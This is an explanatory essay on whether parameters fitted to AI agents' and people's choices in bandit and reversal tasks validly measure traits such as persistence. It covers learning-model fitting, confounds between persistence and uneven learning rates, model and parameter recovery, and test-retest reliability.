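# Construct validation of model-fitted behavioural tasks as a test of what games measure in AI agents

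## Tasks, parameters, dispositions and what validation means

Construct validation means checking whether a test score means what its users take it to mean. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s, largely for personality and intelligence tests. It is at least as necessary for a newer kind of test, in which a subject plays a simple game of repeated choices and a researcher fits a mathematical model to those choices. The fitted numbers, called parameters, are then taken to represent traits such as persistence or speed of learning. Computational psychiatry, which uses such models to study mental disorders, tests people this way, and researchers have begun to test AI agents this way too.

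Suppose an AI agent in a reversal task chooses 100 times between two options, one of which gives a reward on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 20 per cent. After trial 50, the probabilities swap without warning. The agent keeps choosing the option that now gives a reward only 20 per cent of the time through trial 100, and its evaluators report that it is "persistent".

At least one real model has behaved much like this. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) ran exactly this task with Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. In some runs, Centaur settled on the first option early and never switched. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested Minitaur, a smaller model with similar training, on a bandit task (repeated choices between options whose reward chances the player must learn from outcomes).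 The rewards changed during the task, and Minitaur chose correctly 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. That score alone doesn't show whether it kept choosing one option or chose more or less at random.

The evaluators' word "persistent" rests on an inference with four steps:

1. They record the agent's choices and what each choice earned.
2. They fit a model to that record and get a parameter, here a high value for the tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome.
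3. They read the parameter as the amount of a construct, persistence, which nobody observes directly.
4. They expect certain behaviour elsewhere, for instance that the agent will keep calling a broken tool or stick with a hard problem.

The inference can fail at any step. The same choices may fit several combinations of parameters. A high persistence parameter may reflect something other than persistence, such as a preference for the first option listed. Hou suspects a similar preference in another task, where four models, including Minitaur, chose to stop immediately in all 23,750 episodes and "stop" was always the first option. Even a sound measure of persistence in a bandit task may not predict how an agent responds to broken tools, which is what matters to anyone deploying it.

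### Ability, disposition and habit

"Persistent" describes what an agent tends to do, but it is easy to misapply the word to an agent that lacks an ability. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) define an ability as what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition as what it does when its abilities are intact. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability in nearly the same way as an ability, as something the system would usually succeed at if it tried. An agent that cannot detect a reversal at all is therefore bad at the task rather than persistent in any interesting sense.

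One way to tell the cases apart is to tell the agent what the situation calls for and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave language-model agents several groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at any time, and silently changed which one it was. The main score is the product, across these changes, of the share of the agent's calls that went to the working group. Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, so both models evidently already had the ability to switch. The scores of MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32) hardly changed. These two models may have lacked the ability, or may just have followed the instruction poorly.

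GPT-5.5's low starting score was not stubbornness, incidentally. It usually kept calling the working tools and called the others alongside them.

Ability and disposition also relate differently to success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, write the difference down. In the standard model of test performance, more ability never lowers the chance of success. A disposition (they say "propensity") can be too weak or too strong for the job, so they model the chance of success as a hill:

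$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is how much of the disposition the system has, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the ends of the range that the task tolerates, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $a$ sets how steep the sides are, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. If no amount is too much, $b_u$ goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the ordinary ability curve remains. Persistence was not among the four propensities they measured, but the same formula can describe it. A long search with rare rewards has a high $b_l$. A reversal task has a low $b_u$, so an evaluator who sees only that task will see persistence only as failure.

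A disposition can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed habit produces the same response whatever the outcomes. An adaptive disposition is a stable way of changing behaviour as outcomes or circumstances change, so an agent's visible behaviour can vary a great deal while its disposition stays the same.

Suppose an agent thinks the odds are 50 to 1 against a reversal having happened, and then has a run of losses on its favoured option. If the options pay 80 and 20 per cent of the time, each loss is four times as likely after a reversal as before one, so three losses in a row make a reversal more likely than not (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). If they pay 55 and 45 per cent, each loss multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and it takes twenty. An agent that leaves when a reversal has become more likely than not would therefore seem quick to switch in the first game and stubborn in the second. An agent with a habit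 of leaving after a fixed number of losses would leave after the same number in both, so a single game cannot distinguish the rule from the habit.

Ye counts a return to the previously reliable tools as perseveration only if the agent had settled on them first. Without that condition, a return could be mistaken for a habit when the agent never settled on anything or is still exploring.

### Persistence, switching and learning style

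Descriptions of play tend to confuse persistence, learning style and switching. Persistence, as the persistence parameter defines it, is a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its outcome. Learning style is how outcomes change the agent's estimates. Its main parameter is the learning rate, which sets how far one outcome moves the estimated value of an option. Some agents may learn at one rate from wins and at another from losses. Switching is an observable change of choice, and the switch rate is the share of trials on which it happens, which can be calculated without a model.

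The switch rate is appealingly simple, but a low rate can have several causes. The agent may have a strong tendency to repeat its choices. It may have a low learning rate, so that a loss barely lowers its estimate of the option's value. Or it may have a high inverse temperature, the parameter that sets how strictly choices follow the estimated values, so that even a tiny difference in value decides every choice. A high switch rate is also ambiguous, because random choice and very fast learning from losses both raise it. Luck also affects the rate, since an agent that happens to win has little reason to switch.

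In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three language models play two-option bandits with fixed reward chances, with 200 runs of 100 trials per condition. When both options paid 25 per cent of the time and the sampling settings allowed the least randomness, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched options after only 3 per cent of losses. Wang and colleagues called the models rigid and fitted a learning model to their choices. The fitted learning rates were low (0.09 to 0.22), and the inverse temperatures were at or near 5, the upper limit the researchers had set. They attribute the rigidity to slow learning and near-deterministic choice.

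That may be right, but their model had no persistence parameter, so the results could not have shown persistence. A rough calculation suggests that the model is missing something. An option rewarded a quarter of the time has an estimated value of about 0.25. With an inverse temperature of 5, a lead of 0.25 over an option worth nothing gives a 78 per cent chance of choosing the leader, so the fitted model ought to switch on about one trial in five. These language models switched much less often. Leaving out a term for repetition would push the inverse temperature to its ceiling in this way. Wang and colleagues propose adding such a term to test whether the ceiling reflects the models' behaviour or a wrong choice of equation.

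Computational psychiatrists wanted parameters instead of raw scores in good part because the same ambiguity exists in people. Two patients can earn the same number of points for different reasons, and a treatment for slow learning need not help with noisy choice. In *What do reinforcement learning models measure?*, Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) describe the hope of mapping model parameters onto diagnoses or symptoms to gain diagnostic tools and causal explanations. They say this hope assumes that a parameter isolates a specific mental process, and that it belongs to the person, so that someone with a high learning rate in one task also has a high learning rate in the next. They judge the support for both assumptions to be "ambivalent at best, and often negative".

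### What it takes to validate a construct

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses this problem for tests that have no outside standard of correctness. Researchers can check a hiring test against later job performance, but they have no such standard for an anxiety test because no single observable thing is anxiety. The paper defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is then the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that attribute.

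Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to use the test to predict sweating, but saying that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might equally measure academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how far painful shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result would settle the question, but together they fit what a theory of anxiety predicts. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that links constructs to one another and to observable things a nomological network.

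Two of Cronbach and Meehl's remarks apply to the persistent agent. The first is that people who mean different things by a word will disagree about whether a test measures it. Their example is "aggressiveness", which may or may not include repressed hostility. "Persistence" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean repeating a choice regardless of outcome or keeping at a hard task because it might still succeed. The second is that if a temporary influence can move a score over a wide range, the score is limited as evidence of anyone's typical behaviour. One added instruction moved GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86.

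Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. They argued that every test is a "trait-method unit" whose score reflects both the attribute and the method used to measure it, such as the apparatus or question format. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods each and tabulates all the correlations. Evidence is convergent when different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant when a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. In particular, a measure should correlate more strongly with a measure of the same trait by a different method than with a measure of another trait by the same method.

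Validation failed in an old study by Anderson, which measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with both an obstruction box and an activity wheel. Thirst in the box correlated only 0.33 with thirst in the wheel. Hunger and thirst in the wheel correlated 0.87, about as high as either wheel measure correlated with itself on retest. The wheel therefore largely measured something about how animals behave in wheels.

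Evaluators could run the same test with AI agents in place of the animals, estimating persistence and speed of learning in a varied set of agents, once from a bandit task and once from a task with failing tools. If the agents that persist with a bad option in the bandit also persist with failing tools, that is convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence would be a stronger correlation between persistence in the two tasks than between persistence and speed of learning within the bandit. If the correlations resemble Anderson's, the evaluators should report that they have measured only how agents play bandits.

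Methodologists still work on the matrix. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes computing it from statistically estimated traits instead of raw scores, partly because the more elaborate models built on it often fail to converge. But Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Caban (2026) finds in *Measurement Without Validity* that construct validity has had little attention in AI evaluation either.

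### Two kinds of agent

A parameter can describe different things depending on the agent playing. One kind of agent is a policy trained by reward in an environment, which Schulz and Scheuber call a trial-and-error learner. It has never seen text, and it keeps the moves that earn reward. Its tendencies are stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. If reversals were rare in the training environment, sticking with one choice was probably the best strategy there, and a high persistence parameter may reflect that environment more than the agent.

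The other kind is a language model that plays from instructions and a written record of past moves. Wang and colleagues told each model that it was a space explorer looking for gold coins, listed its earlier trips to Planet X and Planet Y with what it had found, and asked it to reply with one letter. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the model received the full history of completed trials and had to predict whether the next response was left or right. The model's weights don't change during such a game, so all the "learning" comes from the growing record.

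Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states that vanish in a fresh conversation from states that survive one. A language model's attachment to Planet X is the first kind, because it disappears when the record is deleted. The way the model responds to such records, such as how readily it moves after three bad trips, is stored in the weights and is the better candidate for a disposition, though instructions also affect it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses this effect, applying system prompts to move a model along a scale from −3 to +3 on a given trait before scoring its answers. The two kinds of agent can also overlap, since developers train language models further by reward in software environments. Both the text such an agent learned from and the environment it practised in then influence how it plays every game.

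## How a sequence of choices becomes a set of parameters

In a bandit task, a person, a trained policy and a language model all leave the same kind of record, a list of choices and the reward that followed each one. To get parameters from this record, researchers assume that the player learned and chose by certain rules. They then search for the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable.

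Under the standard learning rule, which psychologists call the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each option has an estimated value $Q$. After a choice earns a reward $r$ (1 for a win, 0 for nothing), the chosen option's value moves part of the way towards it:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

The difference $r - Q$ is the prediction error, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of it that the player adds to the old estimate. If $\alpha$ is 0, the player learns nothing, and if it is 1, the new estimate equals the latest outcome.

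A logistic choice rule turns the values into probabilities. With two options, the chance of repeating the last choice is

$$P(\text{repeat}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-[\beta(Q_{\text{last}} - Q_{\text{other}}) + \varphi]\big)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\varphi$ is the persistence parameter. The quantity in square brackets is the log-odds of repeating, and when it is 0 the player is equally likely to repeat or switch. Persistence adds the same amount to the log-odds after a win as after a loss. A negative $\varphi$ describes a player who tends to alternate.

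Many researchers let the effect of past choices build up and fade over several trials. Each option then has a choice trace $C$, which starts at 0. When the player chooses the option, $C$ moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards 1, and otherwise it shrinks by the same fraction. The term $\varphi$ becomes $\varphi(C_{\text{last}} - C_{\text{other}})$. With $\tau = 1$, only the last choice matters, as in the formula above.

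*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) separates the task, how the agent plays it, and the step from the agent's internal decision to the recorded action. Its model has a separate parameter for slips in that last step. The standard model has no such parameter, so a slip of the finger or a garbled reply tends to lower the estimated $\beta$ and looks like indecision.

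### One pair of repeat rates, two explanations

Suppose both options start with a value of 0.5, and a player has $\beta = 5$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\varphi = 0.5$. If the first choice wins, its value rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is 0.15 higher than the other option's. The log-odds of repeating the choice are then 5 × 0.15 + 0.5 = 1.25, so the probability of repeating it is 0.78. If the first choice earns nothing, its value falls to 0.35. The log-odds are then 5 × (−0.15) + 0.5 = −0.25, and the probability is 0.44.

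A second player has the same $\beta$ but no persistence, and learns at a rate of 0.5 from gains and 0.1 from losses. A win raises the value to 0.75, so the log-odds are 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. A loss lowers it to 0.45, so the log-odds are 5 × (−0.05) = −0.25. Both match the first player's log-odds, so the two players have the same choice probabilities.

With starting values of 0.5, a player with persistence $\varphi$ and learning rate $\alpha$ always has the same two repeat rates as one with no persistence and learning rates of $\alpha + 2\varphi/\beta$ for gains and $\alpha - 2\varphi/\beta$ for losses, as long as both learning rates stay between 0 and 1. Yet the first player learns equally from gains and losses and has a habit of repeating choices, while the second has no such habit and mostly ignores losses.

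A second trial starts to separate them. The table gives each player's chance of repeating the second choice.

| First two trials | Persistent player | Uneven learner |
|---|---|---|
| A wins, A wins | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| A wins, A loses | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| A loses, A wins | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| A loses, A loses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| A wins, B wins | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| A loses, B loses | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The sequences that leave the options tied are the easiest to interpret. After one loss on each option, both players value A and B equally, so the uneven learner chooses B with probability 0.50. Only persistence can favour B, and it raises the persistent player's probability to 0.62. Having the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference still takes about 130 fresh starts that open with these two losses.

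A win followed by a loss on the same option also helps distinguish the two players. The uneven learner adjusts very little after the loss, so the earlier win still strongly affects its next choice. For the persistent player, a win on the first trial (compared with a loss) adds 1.05 to the log-odds of choosing A a third time, regardless of the second outcome. For the uneven learner, it adds 0.75 if the second trial was a win and 1.35 if it was a loss. The effects of past outcomes therefore interact under unequal learning rates but add up under persistence, and a researcher can test for that interaction without fitting a learning model.

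Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, showed that leaving either persistence or unequal learning rates out of a model can make the other falsely appear in the fit. They first simulated players with a habit of repeating choices and equal learning rates for gains and losses. Fitting a model without persistence produced unequal learning rates. They then simulated players with unequal rates and no such habit, and fitting a model with persistence and a single learning rate produced false persistence. This persistence was negative when the simulated players learned more from losses than from gains. A hybrid model with both features recovered the correct parameters in each case.

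They also had 143 people play online, seeing only the outcomes of the options they chose. When the model left out persistence, these people seemed to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. The difference shrank when the model included the last choice and vanished when it included a fading trace of earlier choices. It also vanished in the comparable part of a published experiment with 20 people. But in Niv and colleagues' data from 16 people, the difference favoured bad outcomes and remained under the hybrid model, with persistence close to zero. So the hybrid model doesn't always explain away unequal learning.

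People probably have both tendencies. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, cite a meta-analysis that detects both, so researchers shouldn't assume that either is absent. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a model of a three-option reversal task that has two learning rates and no persistence, and interprets a higher rate for negative prediction errors as greater sensitivity to losses. A player who tends to switch options regardless of outcome could look much the same under this model.

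### Finding the most likely parameters

Suppose a player picks A and wins, picks A again and gets nothing, then switches to B. The persistent player of the example would do this with probability 0.50 × 0.78 × 0.43 = 0.17, and the uneven learner with probability 0.50 × 0.78 × 0.29 = 0.11. These numbers are the likelihoods of the two sets of parameters, and the record favours persistence by about 1.5 to 1. Since products of many probabilities become tiny, researchers add up logarithms:

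$$\log L(\alpha, \beta, \varphi) = \sum_{t} \log P(c_t \mid \text{choices and rewards before } t)$$

where $c_t$ is the choice on trial $t$. A model that gave every choice a probability of one half would score −69.3 over 100 trials, and a useful one has to do better.

Software then looks for the parameters with the highest score. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is not convex for a wide range of such models. A search that only moves to higher scores can therefore stop at parameters that score better than any nearby but are not the best overall. In the worst case, the time needed to guarantee the best fit grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) advises running the search from many random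 starting points and keeping the best result. It also warns that an estimate on the edge of its permitted range is often a sign of a problem.

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ may be hard to tell apart even with the best fit. The latest outcome affects the next choice through their product, and only the speed at which older outcomes fade depends on $\alpha$ alone. In the worked example, halving $\alpha$ to 0.15 and doubling $\beta$ to 10 would not change either repeat rate.

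Maximum-likelihood fitting produces parameter values even if the player used nothing like these rules. Ostwald and colleagues show that an ideal Bayesian learner in a symmetric two-option bandit behaves like a Rescorla–Wagner learner whose learning rate changes from trial to trial. Fitting the standard model to such a player would still produce a single learning rate, at best some average of the changing ones.

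One hundred choices often give only a rough estimate for any single player. Hierarchical fitting improves on this by estimating a whole group together, on the assumption that each player's parameters come from a common distribution. Its effect is roughly that of a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta_i = w\,x_i + (1 - w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the estimate from player $i$'s own choices and $s$ is its standard error, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the group. Suppose the learning rates in a group average 0.3 with a spread of 0.1, and one player's own choices give an estimate of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2. The weight $w$ is then 0.2, and hierarchical fitting lowers the estimate to 0.38. This is a large improvement if the 0.7 was mostly noise, but it hides a real difference if the player was an unusually fast learner.

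Wang and colleagues fitted their language models this way, treating each run as a player and choosing a prior that favoured small differences between runs. The method can make estimates steadier, but it can't add a term that is missing from the equations.

### Choosing between models

Adding a parameter to a model never lowers its best likelihood, so a fair comparison has to penalise extra parameters. A common way to do this is the Bayesian information criterion, $-2\log L + k\log T$ for a model with best likelihood $L$, $k$ parameters and $T$ trials, where lower is better. Over 100 trials, adding $\varphi$ has to raise the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3 to lower the criterion. For a group of players, researchers often report an exceedance probability, the probability that a given model is the most common one in the group.

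Model comparison ranks only the models that researchers include. In the original analysis of a 20-person experiment, a model with unequal learning rates ranked above the only persistence model tested, in which persistence depended on just the most recent choice. Sugawara and Katahira's reanalysis added a persistence model in which the influence of past choices fades gradually, and that model ranked first.

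The comparison can also pick the wrong model when the right one is among the candidates. To measure how often this happens, researchers simulate data from each candidate and count how often the comparison picks the model that generated the data, a check known as model recovery. In *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, the comparison picked the correct model for 104 of 120 data sets simulated from one candidate and 101 of 120 from the other, so it was wrong about one time in seven.

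Wilson and Collins found model recovery far less reliable in a two-option bandit, even with 1,000 trials. When their simulated players chose fairly noisily, a model combining value learning with persistence was selected for only 30 per cent of the data sets it had generated. When it was selected, the probability that it had generated the data was 97 per cent, assuming all five candidate models were equally likely beforehand. Under those conditions, selecting the combined model is strong evidence of persistence, but there is only weak evidence against persistence when a simpler model is selected. Players who seem to choose at random may not be doing so, because when the random-responding model was selected in the same simulations, the probability that it had generated the data was only 54 per cent.

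### Recovering the parameters

Parameter recovery tests whether the task and the fitting method could measure the parameters if the model were right. The researcher simulates players with known parameter values, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the true values. A weak correlation between the two means that the code has a bug or the task provides too little information. For example, if $\beta$ is near zero, the learned values of the options hardly affect choices, so the learning rate can't be reliably estimated from those choices.

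Researchers sometimes claim more for parameter recovery than it shows. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* presents a recovery analysis with 200 simulated agents as a way to evaluate the model's "validity". *How the self-concept structures social role learning* describes recovery as testing whether a model can "capture the true underlying processes generating the data". That description is accurate for simulated data, where the researchers wrote the process, but it doesn't carry over to data from a real player.

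The worked example shows why. If we simulate players using the model with two learning rates and no persistence, set the rates to 0.5 and 0.1, and refit the model, we will recover those rates given enough trials. If we then fit the same model to the persistent player, whose learning rate is 0.3 for both gains and losses, it will tend to produce unequal rates again. The recovery analysis would not have revealed this error, because the model itself generated every simulated player's choices. Good recovery shows that a model's parameters can be estimated, but not that the model is true of the player, which is why Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario.

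*Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* more aptly compares parameter recovery to internal consistency, the degree to which a questionnaire's items agree with one another, which can be perfect even when the items measure the wrong thing.

In a harder version of the test, the simulated players do something that the fitted model leaves out. Wilson and Collins simulated players with a bias towards the left or right option, then fitted models with and without a term for that bias. Including the term greatly improved the recovery of both the learning rate and the inverse temperature, even though the bias itself was not of interest.

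### Playing the fitted model forward

In the generative check, the researcher simulates the task with the fitted model and compares the simulated behaviour with the real player's. The model generates its own choices and receives the rewards that follow from them. This differs from predicting the next choice, for which the model receives the player's actual history at every step.

Wilson and Collins give an example, taken from Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in which the better-fitting model fails to reproduce the player's behaviour. The player is a simulated value learner in a reversal task, and it tends to make long runs of the same choice. One model repeats earlier choices and ignores reward. The other stays after a win and shifts after a loss. The repeating model fits better because, during a long run, the previous choice nearly always predicts the next one. When simulated, however,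 it can never reverse except by chance. An evaluator who looked only at the fit would have wrongly concluded that the player repeated its choices without learning from reward.

A fitted model can also fail by performing the task better than the agent it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins simulated an agent that ignored the pictures showing which action would be rewarded, then fitted a model that used them. The model predicted this agent's choices better than those of agents that did use the pictures, because this agent's choices were less noisy. But when they simulated the fitted model, it learned the task much better than the agent had.

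How much a pass shows depends on which behaviour the check compares. The persistent player and the uneven learner would both pass a check on how often the player repeats a first choice after a win or a loss. To separate them, the researcher has to compare a behaviour that differs between them, such as what happens when the options are tied. There is also no agreed threshold for a good enough match. Still, this check exposed Centaur's habit of settling on one option and never switching.

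### What goes wrong without persistence

Toyama, Katahira and Kunisato (2023), in *Examinations of Biases by Model Misspecification and Parameter Reliability*, used nearly all of these checks to examine what happens when a model omits persistence. They analysed data from 453 people who played the same online game twice, a month and a half apart. On each trial, the player chose one of two monsters. The game then assigned a 15-point win to one monster and a 15-point loss to either the same monster or the other, and the player received whatever landed on the chosen monster. In one block of 100 trials, the win had an 85% chance of landing on the favoured monster, which changed occasionally, while the loss landed at random. In the other block, the loss followed this pattern and the win landed at random.

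A model with separate learning rates for wins and losses and a fading trace of past choices outperformed three simpler models in both blocks and both sessions, with an exceedance probability above 99 per cent each time. In the first session's block with predictable wins, the median log-likelihood was −35.8 for this model and −44.4 for the model without that trace, which means the typical probability given to each choice rose from roughly 0.64 to 0.70.

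The parameters changed much more than the fit. Leaving out persistence cut the median learning rate in that block from 0.51 to 0.22 for wins and from 0.32 to 0.15 for losses, and raised the median inverse temperature from 4.1 to 6.8. Toyama and colleagues then simulated players with known parameter values. A persistence of 2, about the median among their real players, was enough to halve the estimated learning rates. Above that level, the estimated inverse temperature was more than double the true one. Two people who learn equally fast but differ in persistence would therefore appear to learn at different rates.

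To find the mechanism, they fixed one parameter at its true value and estimated the other. Fixing the inverse temperature ($\beta$) did not improve the estimate of the learning rate, but fixing the learning rate removed most of the error in $\beta$. Their explanation is that a low learning rate keeps the options' values steady, so the same option stays ahead and the model keeps choosing it. But slow learning also keeps the gap between the values small, so $\beta$ has to rise to produce consistent choices. The exception is when one option is clearly better and never changes, because repeating a choice then looks just like following its value, and $\beta$ rises directly.

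The same bias may explain the low learning rates that Wang and colleagues found in language models. Those rates are poor evidence that the models learn slowly until someone refits the data with a persistence term.

The omission may also have distorted a well-known finding, reported in several studies, that people learn faster from outcomes whose pattern keeps changing. Toyama and colleagues reproduced the effect using a model without persistence, but it almost disappeared when they added persistence. They don't consider the finding refuted, since at least one other study found the effect with a persistence term included.

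Simulation also identified the weaker model. Both models reproduced how often people chose the better monster before and after a reversal, so a check based on accuracy alone would have passed both. But the model without persistence switched too often after both wins and losses.

Toyama and colleagues excluded 33 people who had chosen the same monster on more than 90 per cent of the trials in a block. This sensibly guards against inattentive players, but it also removes the most persistent ones, which matters for anyone who wants to measure persistence itself. The same rule would have excluded an agent that chose one option on all 100 trials.

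For the winning model, the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.93 for persistence, 0.76 for inverse temperature and 0.70 for the learning rates. Test-retest reliability, which is how well differences between players survive when they take the same test again, was lower:

| Parameter | Retest correlation, predictable wins | Retest correlation, predictable losses |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for wins | 0.33 | 0.26 |
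| Learning rate for losses | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Inverse temperature | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Persistence | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The same people's questionnaire scores mostly correlated above 0.8 between sessions. Average persistence and inverse temperature also rose in the second session, which Toyama and colleagues attributed to people learning through practice that it is better to stay with an option and ignore an occasional bad result.

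Recovery limits how high these figures could go. If players' true values stayed the same and the errors in the two sessions were independent, the sessions should correlate at about the square of the recovery figure: 0.49 for the learning rates, 0.58 for inverse temperature and 0.86 for persistence. Inverse temperature comes close to its limit, but persistence falls far short, which suggests that players' true persistence changed between sessions.

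However, that last inference is weaker than it looks. The simulated persistence values ran from −10.7 to 12.3, whereas half of the real players fell between 0.83 and 3.23 in the first session's block with predictable wins. Correlations tend to be higher over a wider range, so 0.93 probably overstates how well the task can tell real people apart. A recovery analysis limited to the range where most people fall would show how much of the instability comes from the players and how much from the measurement.

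## Do parameters stay the same over time and across tasks?

If a persistence parameter measures a trait, people with high values this month should also have high values next month, and people who persist in one game should tend to persist in others. Toyama and colleagues found retest correlations of about 0.4 for persistence and lower for the learning rates, which look poor by that standard. But the same choices can look much more or less reliable depending on how researchers analyse them.

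### What a reliability figure contains

Retest studies usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, divide the total into three parts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

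Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between people, $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance from real changes within people between sessions, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance from measurement error. If these are 1, 0.5 and 1, the ICC is 0.4. A game long enough to remove all the error would raise the ICC to 0.67, but no higher, because the players themselves change between sessions.

The ICC also depends on who takes the test. Waltmann and colleagues excluded two of their 40 participants for choosing no better than chance, partly because such outliers add variance between people and could inflate reliability. Adding one agent that chooses at random to a set of similar AI agents would inflate the ICC in the same way, without making the test any better at telling the similar agents apart.

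The opposite problem is common in psychology, where many tasks come from experiments designed to make people behave alike. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) quotes Cronbach, who co-wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity, as saying that "individual differences have been an annoyance rather than a challenge to the experimenter". In the Stroop task, for example, people find it harder to name the colour of blue ink when the ink spells the word "red". *Reliability and statistical power* explains that this effect is easy to demonstrate even in a small sample, but its retest reliability is often low. Similarly, a bandit task could show conclusively that people learn from reward and still be a bad way to rank them.

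Of the two common versions of the ICC, the consistency version measures only whether people keep their places relative to one another, while the agreement version is also lower if everyone's score shifts, as can happen with practice. The difference between the two can be large. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, average sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and another three days later, then levelled off. A first session may therefore partly measure unfamiliarity with the game.

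Unreliable scores also weaken correlations with anything else. Psychologists call this attenuation, and the formula for it is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If two games measured exactly the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.4, their scores would correlate at only 0.4. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* demonstrated the effect on real data by repeatedly throwing away part of the data from pairs of tasks. As reliability fell, so did the average correlation between the tasks. Low reliability also shrinks differences between groups, such as patients and healthy people, a point that *Clarifying the reliability paradox* makes against several papers that had denied it.

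Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* does this for the Stroop task and a similar test of ignoring distractions. With reliabilities of 0.46 to 0.66, an observed correlation of about 0.3 between people's loss of speed and their loss of accuracy becomes about 0.5. Measurement error therefore hid part of the relationship, but the two measures were still far from interchangeable after the correction.

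### Retest results depend on the fitting

Results for bandit and reversal tasks vary widely. In three bandit tasks that people repeated after six weeks, *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports ICCs between 0.11 and 0.51 for exploration parameters. Waltmann and colleagues found reliability estimates covering almost the whole range from "poor" to "excellent" in a single data set.

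Waltmann and colleagues had participants play a reversal task twice, a week apart. Each session had 160 choices between two cards, one winning 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the cards swapped roles five times. They measured perseveration without a learning model, as how often a player chose the same wrong card again after two losses in a row. The simple proportion had an ICC of 0.35. Estimating it with a separate hierarchical regression for each session lowered the ICC to 0.25, and using a single regression for both sessions raised it to 0.72. For switching after a loss, the corresponding ICCs were 0.77, 0.79 and 0.97.

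The learning parameters were even more sensitive to the method. Maximum-likelihood estimates, which use only each player's own choices, generally had very poor reliability. Hierarchical estimates of the best-fitting model's parameters had fair to excellent reliability. Waltmann and colleagues then simulated players from the fitted parameters and analysed the simulated choices with both methods. The average ICC of the learning rate was 0.19 with maximum likelihood and 0.71 with hierarchical fitting, and this gap came entirely from the analysis because the simulated players were the same.

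The pull towards the group average is strongest for uncertain estimates, so it mainly removes error rather than the differences that a retest study is meant to detect. If it shrank every estimate by the same fraction, the correlation between sessions wouldn't change.

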